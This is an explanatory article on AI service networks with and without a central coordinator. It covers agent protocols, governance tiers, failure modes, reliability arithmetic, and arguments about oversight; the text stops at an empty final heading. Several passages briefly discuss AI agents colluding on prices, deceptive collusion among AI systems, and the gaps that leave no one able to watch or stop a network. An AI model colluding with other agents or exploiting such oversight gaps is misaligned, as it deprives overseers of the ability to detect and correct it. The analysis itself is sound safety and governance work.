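# Networks of AI Services Without a Central Coordinator: Reliability and Oversight

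## What a network of AI services without a coordinator is

An AI service is an AI model or agent that others can call over a network to do a task, such as pricing an insurance policy or finding the tariff code for a crate of tools. A composite system is one whose result depends on several AI services working together. Engineers can build one from services that belong to different firms. The familiar way to do this is with a coordinator, a component or organisation that assigns the work, receives the results and can overrule the services. Papers on language-model agents often call the coordinator an orchestrator.

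In a network without a coordinator, AI services find, call and pay one another, and nobody is in charge of the whole. People who design and study these systems disagree about whether that is an improvement. Some hold that it makes a system more reliable because there is no single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure stops everything. Others hold that it makes errors, responsibility and control harder to manage because nobody sees the whole network or can stop it.

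Some AI services are plain models that take a request and return an answer. Others are agents, which plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for Australia's AI Safety Institute, counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The loop matters for composite systems because an agent can call further services while it works, so a firm that uses one agent may also be using those services without knowing it.

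The definition of a coordinator is fairly narrow. A directory that lists which firms offer which services is not a coordinator, because it doesn't assign work or overrule anyone. But services may be unable to find each other without the directory, so a network without a coordinator can still have a single point of failure.

### Three meanings of "decentralised"

"Decentralised" can refer to who directs the work, who runs the parts, or who sets the rules. A system can be decentralised in one respect and fully centralised in another.

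In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute report, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) looked only at agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. They still found quite different arrangements, from a central orchestrator with specialised delegates to a swarm of agents that solve a problem together. No agent directs a swarm, but one firm controls every agent in it. The opposite case is a freight company whose orchestrator calls the services of a dozen other firms. One component directs all the work, but different organisations run the services, and none of them can inspect or command the others.

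| System | Who directs the work | Who runs the parts | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's agents working as peers | The agents, among themselves | One firm | That firm |
| One orchestrator calling many firms' services | The orchestrator | Many firms | Mostly the orchestrator's owner, by contract |
| A marketplace of buying and selling agents | Each firm, for its own agents only | Many firms | The marketplace operator |
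| A coordinator-free network on the open web | Nobody, over the whole | Many firms | Nobody; firms may adopt shared standards |

Agent protocols differ in the same way. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a study of attacks on such protocols, compares one that links two agents directly, one that supports decentralised discovery across domains, and one that coordinates participants through a central service.

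Counting firms, as the table does, can also mislead. If five firms all rent the same underlying model, a flaw in that model can make all five services go wrong at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw.

### A shipment booked through five firms

Suppose an importer in Hamburg buys 2,000 cordless drills from a factory in Vietnam and instructs its agent to get them delivered by the end of March. The job has five parts, each handled by a different firm's service. The quotes service collects prices from carriers. The routing service picks ports and sailings. The customs classification service finds the tariff code for the goods, which determines the duty. The insurance service prices and issues cover for the cargo, and the payment service transfers the money.

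In the coordinated version, the importer's agent is the coordinator. It calls the quotes service, compares the offers and picks a carrier. It passes that choice to the routing service and gets back a sailing. It sends a description of the drills to the customs classification service and receives a code, then sends the route and the value of the goods to the insurer. It instructs the payment service to pay only once it has all four answers. The topology, or pattern of who sends messages to whom, is a star. If the tariff code is for unpowered hand tools but the insurance certificate mentions lithium batteries, the agent has both documents, so it has a chance to catch the mismatch. It can also discard a bad answer and try another firm, but if it crashes halfway, the booking stops.

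Without a coordinator, the importer's agent sends the order and a spending limit to the quotes service. Carrier prices depend on the route, so the quotes service finds a routing service and hands it part of the job. The routing service needs a tariff code to work out which border formalities apply, so it calls the customs classification service. The routing service then forwards the code and the sailing to an insurer, the insurer's agent calls the payment service, and a confirmation passes back along the chain to Hamburg. Each firm has dealt only with its direct neighbours (three for the routing service and fewer for the others), so none of them, including the importer, has seen all the answers.

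The same five firms run the same five services in both versions. Only the direction of the work has changed.

The example is somewhat more advanced than current practice. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe agents from the company HappyRobot that already negotiate carrier rates and handle booking for freight operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, but these agents still mostly deal with humans on the carrier's side. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and startups, they found few systems designed for agents to coordinate with one another. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent acts as a coordinator, handing sub-tasks to worker agents.

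### Discovery, delegation, reply and payment

Such a booking uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and soon handed to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, connects one agent to another. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) describes A2A as the protocol for traffic between organisations and MCP as the one for internal tools and data sources. But an agent can also use MCP to reach a tool that an outside party runs.

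*Discovery.* The routing service has to find a customs classification service that it has never dealt with. Under A2A, each agent has an agent card, a structured file that its operator normally publishes at a standard address on the firm's web domain. The card names the agent, lists its skills and states how callers must authenticate. But a caller needs to know the domain before it can find the card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, point out that A2A defines no discovery mechanism, so callers get addresses from a curated registry, from a manually entered setting, or by trying the standard address on a domain they already know. A network without a coordinator may well still depend on a central registry.

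A firm can also sign its card cryptographically. The signature lets a caller verify who published the card and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't verify that the contents are true, so a correctly signed card can still advertise a skill the agent lacks.

*Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a caller delegates work to a remote agent. The caller authenticates and sends a message containing text, files or structured data. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task and gives it an identifier. The task passes through named states, such as "submitted" and "working", and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause while the remote agent waits for more information or a credential. For example, the customs agent might pause to ask whether the drills ship with their batteries.

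To classify the drills, the customs agent may have to search a tariff database. It does this through MCP, and the search is not visible to the routing service. The agent runs inside an application that MCP calls a host. A client within the host keeps a connection to one server, which offers the database search as a tool that the model can invoke.

The remote agent returns its result as an "artifact", which is A2A's word for an output such as a document or a block of data. The agent is opaque, meaning that the caller cannot see its reasoning, memory or tools. The caller therefore cannot tell whether the customs agent did the work itself or passed it to a sixth firm. The status "completed" means only that the remote agent has declared the job finished, and A2A has no task state to show whether the tariff code is right.

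*Payment.* A separate standard, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), handles the authorisation to pay. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes shopping and merchant agents that communicate over A2A from product search to order fulfilment and use AP2 for the payment step. By April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation, more than 60 organisations in payments and finance supported AP2. Card networks have built their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues date to January 2026 in Australia, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made it. Token-based networks such as Bittensor build payment into the network. In the coordinator-free booking, each service may owe money to the service it called, so the importer's permission to spend has to be passed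 from service to service along with the work.

The two protocols are at very different stages of use. MCP is now ordinary infrastructure. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that downloads of MCP's software kits exceeded 400 million a month in July, four times the level at the start of the year. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), whose author updated its tracker in November 2026, counted about 656 million downloads of the two main kits in 30 days. It also counted 64,935 servers in the official registry, up from close to 2,000 a year before. Downloads are a crude measure because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but growth on that scale still suggests heavy use.

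The evidence of A2A's adoption is mixed. The Agentic AI Foundation, which accepted the protocol as a hosted project in August 2026, says more than 150 organisations support it and names systems in production, such as Huawei's, where the phone assistant Celia hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. These figures come from the protocol's promoters, and a company can endorse a standard with little effort. The foundation's project page, *Agent2Agent (A2A)*, gives a somewhat firmer number of 262 organisations that have contributed to the project.

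Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains for agent cards and found only 310 valid ones, or about one domain in 116,000. The probe measures the services that a stranger's agent could find unaided, which matter most for coordinator-free networks. It misses cards that firms keep in private registries, so it cannot measure A2A's total use. Firms most likely run A2A mainly inside their own platforms and with partners they already have.

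### Three tiers of governance

A protocol fixes the form of the messages but does not determine who can make a badly behaved service change its conduct. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers on this basis, using the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone on the whole system. The shipment would be an example if a single freight company ran all five services. Trust is based on provenance, since the company knows directly where each agent came from.

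Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The members may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. Here the five firms would belong to a freight exchange with a contract, common message formats and a procedure for disputes. Each firm would still govern its own service and could not access or control the others, so the firms would rely on the exchange to trust one another.

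In *open environments*, no central authority governs the agents. The quotes service finds a routing service on the public web, and no contract or platform binds the two. Firms may voluntarily adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure such as identity registries. If they don't, it is sensible for an agent to distrust its counterparties at first and check all their claims.

A firm can misjudge its tier because the tier depends on the weakest common rules in the system. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may run a customer-service agent under what looks like singular governance until a customer sends their own agent to talk to it. The system then contains an agent that the company does not govern. A firm moves between tiers by deciding where to deploy, so this can happen without any improvement in technology. As the firm moves to tiers with weaker common rules, it can see less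 of the system. At the extreme is what the report terms the population-scale monitoring gap, where no single participant can see patterns across many agents.

The three tiers concern rules and don't determine who directs the work, so agents can work as peers at any tier. The tiers differ in how much power anyone has to intervene when the peers go wrong.

### Crashes, silent failures and Byzantine faults

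A service that crashes stops replying. If the insurance service goes offline, the caller waits, gives up and tries another insurer. This is a nuisance, but the caller can tell from the missing reply that something is wrong, and a spare service is a good remedy.

A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives with no sign that anything went wrong. For example, the customs classification service returns the wrong code, the one for unpowered hand tools, correctly formatted and with the task marked "completed". The importer pays the wrong duty and finds out only if an officer opens a crate. A spare service does not help, because nothing prompts anyone to call it.

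A silent failure can happen even when no single service is at fault. Reid and colleagues describe handoffs between organisations in which the sender and receiver interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently. If the quotes service uses it for the day the goods arrive and the routing service treats it as the day the ship sails, the drills will be late even though both services work as their makers intended. Gradient's 2025 report makes the general point that agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe together.

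A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way, including deceptively. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack by messenger even though some of them are traitors. A quotes service with such a fault could report one price to the importer and another to the insurer, or confirm a booking it never made. Corrupted data can cause this behaviour as well as fraud. Strictly speaking, the category includes the other two kinds of fault, stopping and being quietly wrong, but people usually use the term when a component may send different messages to different neighbours. This is a particular worry in a network where the neighbours have no common place to compare what they received.

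### Reliability and oversight

Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A customs service that classifies the drills correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, from the same description, is capable but unreliable. For a composite system, the trial is the whole booking, so reliability is how often the drills arrive on the terms the importer ordered, given that some services will fail along the way.

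Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. It can fall while reliability rises. Suppose that whenever an insurer is offline, the routing service picks another from a registry within a second. More bookings go through, but the clerk in Hamburg no longer knows which firm insured the cargo or on what terms. More oversight can also make the network less reliable. If the importer insists that the clerk approve all five steps, the clerk sees every decision, but bookings fail whenever the clerk is ill or a quote expires before anyone has approved it. People who praise coordinator-free networks for their reliability and people who distrust them for their lack of oversight could therefore both be right about the same system.

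Accountability requires an identifiable party who has to explain a harm and bear its consequences. It can exist without oversight. For example, a court might hold the insurer to a policy that its agent issued without any human watching.

Eon, a cloud data company, is a small real example of the trade. Rachel Neriya Schifter writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that Eon moved three specialist agents out of its assistant's own process and connected them through A2A. She reports that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (the record of where an answer came from) for a second person to check the answer. Eon would still choose A2A again. Its engineers could work on the gap because they had built the assistant. In the Hamburg booking, five other firms would hold the missing records.

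## The case that removing the coordinator makes systems more reliable

Besides reliability, people who propose AI networks without a coordinator usually want hospitals to keep control of their data, small developers to find customers, and no company to dominate the field. Their proposals differ in what they would remove.

### What the proposals would remove

Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab state the position most directly in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*. They describe a "Coordinatorless" system in which people and organisations connect with one another without a central orchestrator. They object that an orchestrator concentrates control over access in a few hands, so everyone else's incentives have to align with the orchestrator's. They compare their network to the web, where anyone who follows the agreed protocols can put up a site without needing approval from a particular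 company.

Much of the paper concerns training models on scattered data, so only part of it applies to services that call one another. But its reliability claim is general. Singh and colleagues write that spreading responsibility and control over many parties "reduces the risk of catastrophic failures stemming from a single compromised component". They base this claim on the design and give no failure rates.

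SingularityNET, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is an attempt to build such a network. In an interview with Big Think, Goertzel describes AIs that compete to provide services but also cooperate, so that the whole becomes "a society and economy of minds". The network uses a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no single computer can rewrite it. According to SingularityNET's early documentation, agents advertise their services on the ledger. An agent that needs a service gets a list of providers from the ledger and negotiates with one. The negotiation produces a signed description of the service that neither side can change afterwards. A shared vocabulary defines each type of service, so that buyer and seller mean the same thing by a term such as "face recognition".

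The documentation gives the example of a company that wants its documents summarised. One agent takes the order, summarises the text and assembles the final product. It pays outside agents to resolve ambiguous words, pick out the people and objects the company cares about, summarise video and recognise faces. The software lets the first agent check in advance whether all the agents it depends on can do their parts.

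The summarising agent coordinates this one job, since it assigns the work and receives the results, but SingularityNET has no coordinator that every job must go through. Another agent could offer the same summaries, and each subcontractor could have its own subcontractors that are not visible to the first agent.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, argue against a central auditor, a single organisation or model that checks everyone's AI outputs. Much of their argument also applies to a coordinator that receives every result and can overrule it, because it can act as an auditor, although an auditor need not assign any work. They say a central auditor gives attackers one target, that outsiders can't inspect how it reaches its verdicts, and that it can't keep up with the volume of reasoning modern models produce. It also needs to see that reasoning, which puts the model's owner at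 risk of having it copied. They propose having many auditors vote instead, with money at stake.

They also point out that a language model acting as judge has biases, such as preferring longer answers and answers from its own family of models. If one judge checks everything, the same bias affects every verdict. This point seems stronger than the one about attackers, because it applies even when the auditor is honest and working normally.

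### How far Drexler's AI services support the case

Comprehensive AI Services, a model of advanced AI by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, can look like another proposal of this kind. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI could be a growing collection of services, including services that develop new ones, rather than a single agent pursuing open-ended goals. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

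Part of Drexler's argument supports the case for networks of separate services. Engineers make complex systems safer by comparing rival proposals, sending them to independent reviewers and asking a hostile team to attack them. These methods need contributors that are independent of one another, and Drexler thinks a world of separate services would supply them naturally. He also argues that deceptive collusion among AI systems is hard to sustain when there are many systems with different histories, information and objectives, and when a single critic can expose the deception. He says that adding more untrusted components can improve safety in a suitable architecture.

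But Drexler argues against the single all-purpose agent, and his model still has coordinators. Some of its services coordinate others, and the full model includes a service that presents all the rest through one seamless interface. One of his examples of specialisation is a translation system in which a managerial component acts as a small coordinator, sending fragments of sentences to a few "experts" chosen from thousands.

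Drexler is neutral on centralisation. He says automated AI research is compatible with both concentrated and dispersed development, and that concentration might make central control easier while dispersal might let institutions monitor one another. He also warns that services coupled together could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and calls for more research on preventing this. His work can be cited to support using diverse, separately tested parts, but not to support removing the coordinator.

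### No single point of failure

If every job passes through one coordinator, every job stops when the coordinator crashes. Huang and colleagues make the same point about AI providers, whose outages bring down thousands of applications at once. An attacker who takes over the coordinator also controls all the work, whereas one who takes over the insurance service in the Hamburg booking controls only the insurance.

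How much this matters depends on how many people share the coordinator. In the coordinated version of the Hamburg booking, the coordinator is the importer's own agent, so a crash stops one shipment. If a freight platform coordinates bookings for 1,000 importers, a crash stops all of their bookings.

A coordinator that is much more reliable than the services it directs lowers the success rate only slightly on average. If the five services together complete 90% of bookings and the coordinator works 99% of the time, then 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, of bookings succeed. Removing the coordinator would gain less than one percentage point, assuming the services do equally well without it.

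The better argument is that a shared coordinator makes failures happen together. If each of the 1,000 importers loses one booking in a hundred at scattered times, carriers and customs brokers can absorb the rebooking. The same average loss rate is much worse if all the importers lose their bookings on the same day, because there may be no spare capacity to rebook them.

Removing the coordinator leaves some shared parts in place. SingularityNET keeps its listings on a ledger with many copies, so it doesn't depend on one company's directory. But all its agents still rely on the ledger's software and the shared vocabulary, and having many copies doesn't correct a mistake in either.

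### Replacing services that fail

The second argument is that services can replace one another. The SingularityNET white paper, which Bitcoin Magazine quotes, promises that agents can "exchange work and subcontract with a high degree of flexibility". If an insurer goes offline, the routing service can hire another without asking anyone's permission. A slow or expensive insurer should lose business to better ones.

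Spare services can make a job with many steps much more reliable. Suppose a job has ten steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the job fails if any step fails. The whole job then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If each step has a spare service that also succeeds 95% of the time, a step fails only when both services fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole job succeeds about 97.5% of the time.

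A caller can also ask three services the same question and take the answer that at least two of them give. The chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 85.7%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 13.5%. The chance that at least two are right is therefore about 99.3%.

| Arrangement at each of ten steps | One step succeeds | Whole job succeeds | Calls if every step runs |
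|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| One service and a backup, every failure noticed | 99.75% | 97.5% | about 10.5 |
| One service and a backup, half of failures noticed | 97.4% | 77% | about 10.3 |
| Majority of three services | 99.3% | 93% | 30 |

The 97.5% figure assumes that the caller notices every failure in time to call the backup. It also assumes that the two services fail independently, so that one failing does not make the other more likely to fail. If instead one in five of each service's failures had a common cause, such as a flaw in a model that both firms rent, the whole job would succeed only about 89% of the time.

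Majority voting doesn't require anyone to notice a failure beforehand, but it also assumes that errors are independent, and the caller must be able to compare the answers. A caller can check whether three tariff codes for the same drills match, but three insurance quotes may all differ without any of them being wrong.

None of this arithmetic depends on the absence of a coordinator. In the coordinated booking, the importer's agent could also call a second insurer or poll three customs services. The arithmetic supports having many interchangeable services, but it counts against coordinators only if an open network would offer more alternatives than a coordinator would. This is plausible when the coordinator is a platform that has signed up only two insurers, or owns one of them, but much less plausible when the coordinator is the importer's own agent and can search the same open market as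 everyone else.

### Knowledge that stays with local operators

The firm with the most direct knowledge often runs the best service. A marine insurer may know which warehouses flood, and a carrier knows which of its own sailings tend to run late. Neither is likely to hand its records to a platform that also serves its rivals. Singh and colleagues make a similar argument about medical data, where privacy and competition keep hospitals' patient records separate from laboratories' trial results. They compare the choice between centralised and decentralised AI to that between central planning and free markets, and accept that both extremes have pitfalls.

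Drexler's account of specialisation supports removing the coordinator less than it first seems to. He observes that the work of managing a chemical plant overlaps only a little with the specialised knowledge of the people whose tasks have to be coordinated. If managers need so little of that knowledge, a coordinator can do its job without having it. The insurer can keep its flood records to itself and still answer a coordinator's request for a price.

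Federated learning combines local knowledge with central direction. Each participant, such as a hospital, trains a model on its own records and sends the resulting changes, rather than the records, to a central server that combines them. Singh and colleagues criticise the method for depending on that server. But they also report that training slows and results get worse when participants' data differ, and that existing methods deal with this by having the server correct individual contributions, which they acknowledge is difficult in a decentralised setting. For this task, at least, the coordinator currently makes the system work better.

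The remaining argument is that some organizations may take part only if there is no coordinator. A hospital that distrusts whoever runs the server may refuse to join, leaving the system without the hospital's knowledge. A network without a coordinator would be more reliable in this respect if it attracted good services that no coordinator could recruit. Whether it would is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between hospitals and freight companies.

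### Censorship and monopoly

A user who can't get a service has the same problem whether the coordinator crashed or its owner decided to withhold the service. A freight platform might drop an insurer that competes with the platform's own, or quietly put its own routing service at the top of every list. An importer who has to book through the platform can't avoid this.

Goertzel's case for decentralisation is mostly of this kind. In *Distributed, decentralized, and democratized artificial intelligence*, Montes and Goertzel (2019) say that an oligopoly of centralised corporations dominates AI and serves its own stakeholders. They add that many businesses need AI services they can't afford to build, and that independent developers lack visibility and income. Huang and colleagues want a network for checking AI outputs that no single entity can "censor, manipulate, or shut down".

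A ledger with many copies offers some protection, because no one company can delete a listing from it or rewrite an agreement after the fact. But the ledger can't ensure that buyers see the listing. API Evangelist's *SingularityNET* describes the present platform as a marketplace where developers publish services and customers pay in a digital token. SingularityNET's code repositories describe the index behind the marketplace application as "a curated set of Services", so a buyer who relies on that application sees what the curators have included.

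Singh and colleagues expect this sort of drift. They warn that decentralised systems can become centralised again, and cite cryptocurrency exchanges, which have gained immense control in a field that set out to avoid it. They don't object to large players as such, but want to keep entry easy and standards open so that users can leave a dominant firm for a rival. This claim is more modest and more credible than the claim that nobody can control the network. The protection against removal would also prevent anyone from striking a fraudulent insurer from the ledger.

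### Silent failures and the choice of a backup

The first objection to the case is that the arithmetic assumes callers notice every failure. Callers notice crashes, but a silent failure gives them no reason to switch to the backup. If callers notice only half of all failures, the ten-step job with backups succeeds about 77% of the time instead of 97.5%. If they notice none, it succeeds 60% of the time, the same as with no backups. Singh and colleagues concede that decentralising AI does nothing to cure hallucination, the tendency of models to produce confident falsehoods. Hallucinations are often silent failures.

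Voting partly solves this problem. If one of three customs services returns the wrong code, the other two outvote it. If two return different wrong codes, the caller gets three different codes and at least knows there is an error. But voting takes three calls at every step, and without a coordinator each caller has to decide for itself whether the extra calls are worth paying for. The routing service decides how many customs services to pay, but the importer bears much of the loss from a wrong code.

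Someone also has to choose the backup. On an open network, anyone can list a service and describe it however they like. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating such services, calls this a discovery dilemma because buyers can't tell reliable providers from fraudulent ones. Voluntary ratings recorded on blockchains don't help much, since there are fewer than 4,000 in total and manipulating the median reputation in active marketplaces costs about a quarter of a cent. *Anduin* would instead base ratings on completed payments, so that a seller would have to spend real money to fake customers.

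Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues at the SingularityNET Foundation were working on this problem years earlier. In *A Reputation System for Marketplaces* (2019), they wanted a system that would expose agents who inflate their reputations with worthless fake services and rank honest agents fairly. Simulations in *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (2019) found that such a system reduced losses to scams in a healthy market. In an unhealthy market, however, it increased those losses from 0.06% to between 0.48% and 1.28% in three different settings, and the measure of scammers' profit rose from 2.2% to between 13.6% and 36.5%. Overall utility still improved by 1% to 6%. Presumably some scammers earned good scores and the system then sent them customers, which would make ratings least effective in the markets where they are most needed.

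Other projects test services directly. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes proposals to score AI services on dedicated datasets and to confiscate tokens from those that act maliciously. These scores are harder to fake than customer ratings, but someone has to pick the datasets and decide what counts as malicious.

Even an accurate ranking can reduce the benefit of having many suppliers. The 2019 simulations included a "Winner Take All" rule, under which agents choose the top-ranked suppliers. If every routing service followed this rule, most of them would choose the same insurer, and its failure would affect them all at once. Choosing at random among all suppliers above some threshold spreads the risk but sends more work to weaker ones.

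Singh and colleagues propose that participants choose partners by a reputation score that changes with past performance and current availability. To help with this, they propose "super-nodes", well-resourced members of the network that check model quality and watch for security threats, and they write that these "must become intelligent coordinators".

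## The case for keeping a coordinator

Singh and colleagues want to do without an orchestrator, but their "super-nodes" would do part of an orchestrator's work. Defenders of the coordinator would say this was inevitable, because a composite system needs a place to compare results, a party that can see the whole job, and a way to stop it. They would argue that a service that has information only about its neighbours can't provide any of these.

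### Seeing the whole job

In the coordinated Hamburg booking, the importer's agent could catch the mismatch between the tariff code and the insurance certificate because it held both documents. Without a coordinator, only the insurer holds both, and checking tariff codes is not part of an insurer's job.

A mismatch between documents is only one way a network can fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete, for example on price. The paper also lists seven risk factors for these failures. Of these, network effects, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group of agents has but no single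 member has) bear most directly on whether anyone needs to see the whole network.

How much a coordinator can do about these risks depends on whose coordinator it is:

| Risk | How it might arise in freight | The importer's own agent | A platform shared by many importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Two services read "deadline" differently | Can fix one meaning for this job | Can fix one meaning for every job |
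| Conflict | Two importers' agents hold out for a better rate on the last space and both miss the sailing | Sees its own side only | Sees both sides and can divide the space |
| Collusion | Carriers' pricing agents learn to keep rates high | Sees a handful of quotes | Can compare thousands of quotes |
| Network effects | A wrong weight passes from service to service | Can check it against the order | Can check it against the order |
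| Destabilising dynamics | Pricing agents react to one another and rates soar | Can refuse to buy | Can cap prices or suspend trading |
| Emergent agency | Narrow services together do what none could do alone | Sees one job | Might see a pattern across jobs |

The importer's own agent can deal with most problems inside one booking, but it can detect almost none of the others. Only the shared platform might be able to handle every problem on the list, but if it crashed, 1,000 importers' bookings would stop on the same day. The oversight case for a coordinator is therefore strongest for the kind that poses this reliability risk.

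The platform's operator also has to monitor the platform. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. Amazon ran the marketplace but did not stop the prices from rising that far.

A harder case is services that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues give the example of three systems that together might design dangerous new compounds: one plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third synthesises chemicals. Each operator would see only a routine request, while a coordinator would see all the requests. But if a customer set out to make such a compound, the coordinator would be acting for that customer, so a coordinator protects other people only if it also answers to someone besides the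 customer.

### The information argument

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, March 31, 2026) expresses the preference for a central coordinator mathematically. It compares a network of services with a single central decision maker.

They model a composite system as a network that makes one final choice, such as which tariff code to declare. Call the right answer Y. The services can't see Y, but they receive signals about it. Some signals are common to all of them, such as the importer's order, and some are private, such as the result of a database search that one service runs. Call all the signals together S. The services pass messages forward, without loops, until the last one makes a choice A. A loss function ℓ(A, Y) measures how bad that choice is, and V(S) is the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve by choosing on the basis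 of S. For every network of this kind, Ao and colleagues prove that

expected ℓ(A, Y) ≥ V(S).

No network can do better than an ideal central decision maker who has all the same signals, S, including the private ones. The network's choice depends only on S and some randomness that carries no further information about the right answer, Y. A central decision maker who held all of S could therefore work through every service's steps alone and make the same choice with the same probabilities, and may also find a better rule.

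Adding a critic that rereads the same documents therefore can't lower the limit V(S), but a check that brings in new information, such as a fresh search of the tariff database, can. It also follows that a network may beat a single agent in a test because it had better tools. Ao and colleagues think better tools explain many of the gains that researchers have credited to teamwork among agents.

Their next question is what a handoff costs. Suppose the services pass the evidence down a chain as messages M₀, M₁ and so on to M_L, where M₀ is the full evidence. If the final service gives a probability for each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the right one, the total loss from the handoffs is

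I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L).

Each term is the information about Y lost from one message to the next. No term can be negative, so a service late in the chain can't restore what an earlier one dropped.

The length of a message is a poor guide to this loss. Suppose a customs service has twelve inspection appointments, numbered 1 to 12, with the first six in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. It has booked one for a haulier, with each equally likely, and can send the haulier one word about it. The haulier has to decide whether to send the truck in the morning or the afternoon. If the word is "morning" or "afternoon", the haulier always gets it right. If the word is "odd" or "even", the haulier gets it right half the time, the same as by guessing, because each half of the day has three odd and three even appointments. Both messages are true and contain one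 bit of information. But if odd-numbered appointments take place at the north gate and even-numbered ones at the south gate, a driver choosing a gate needs to know "odd" or "even", and "morning" or "afternoon" is no better than guessing.

Whoever writes a report has to know what the reader will use it for. A customs service in a chain may not know who will read its report two steps later. A coordinator knows what the job is for and can ask for the wording the reader needs. It doesn't need everybody's evidence to do this, which makes this advantage more useful in practice than the theorem.

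Ao and colleagues also tested a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The model answered 90.7% correctly when it worked alone. They then arranged copies of it in relays. They told the first agent to analyze the question without answering it, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. On a subset of 50 questions, relays of three agents scored 75.2% when the agents passed on a probability for each option and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

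These conditions are harsh, since a sensible designer would let the agent that answers see the question. They also measure the effect of losing information rather than the effect of having no coordinator. A coordinator that reads only brief summaries from its services can lose information in the same way, because it is the last agent in a relay.

Another result from Ao and colleagues counts against real coordinators. An ideal decision maker can't do worse with a search tool than without one, because it can ignore whatever the search returns. But when they let GPT-4.1 mini search Wikipedia, its accuracy on the same questions fell to 87.2%. A real coordinator that receives everything may likewise make worse choices than one that receives a little.

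### What independent firms keep from a centre

The central decision maker in the theorem knows whatever any service knows, but independently run firms have good reasons to withhold information. Hammond and colleagues call information a strategic asset, which any selfish party has a natural incentive to protect. A carrier that would accept $3,000 for a container has reason to ask for $3,600 and hide the lower figure from the importer's coordinator. More capable AI may not help, because the carrier withholds the figure out of self-interest, not because it has difficulty communicating.

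Others may not believe a firm even when it wants to be open. In the standard example, the seller of a good used car wants to reveal its true condition, but the buyer can't take the seller's word, so the sale may fall through. Hammond and colleagues discuss possible remedies, including software agents that disclose private information only with a guarantee that doing so won't leave them worse off. They leave putting such schemes into practice to future work.

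The inequality still holds when firms keep secrets, but it then compares the network with a centre that doesn't exist. It also assumes a single loss function. The importer, the carrier and the insurer lose from different things, so there may be no one choice that is best for the whole. Ao and colleagues have a further result that reduces designing a network to finding the best way to compress its evidence, but they limit it to cases where every service has the same evidence. With private signals, they write, the problem becomes one of team decisions, which is much less tractable.

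A fairer comparison is between a coordinator that receives guarded reports from everyone and services that receive guarded reports from their neighbours. It isn't obvious which would have more information. An insurer might warn a routing service it has worked with for years about a warehouse that floods, but say nothing to a coordinating platform that also serves its rivals. But a platform can make disclosure a condition of joining.

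The remaining argument for a coordinator is that it can compare the answers firms hand over anyway. The tariff code and the insurance certificate are not secret, so a coordinator can see that they describe different goods without access to either firm's records. This claim is much weaker than the theorem's, but it applies to firms as they actually are.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

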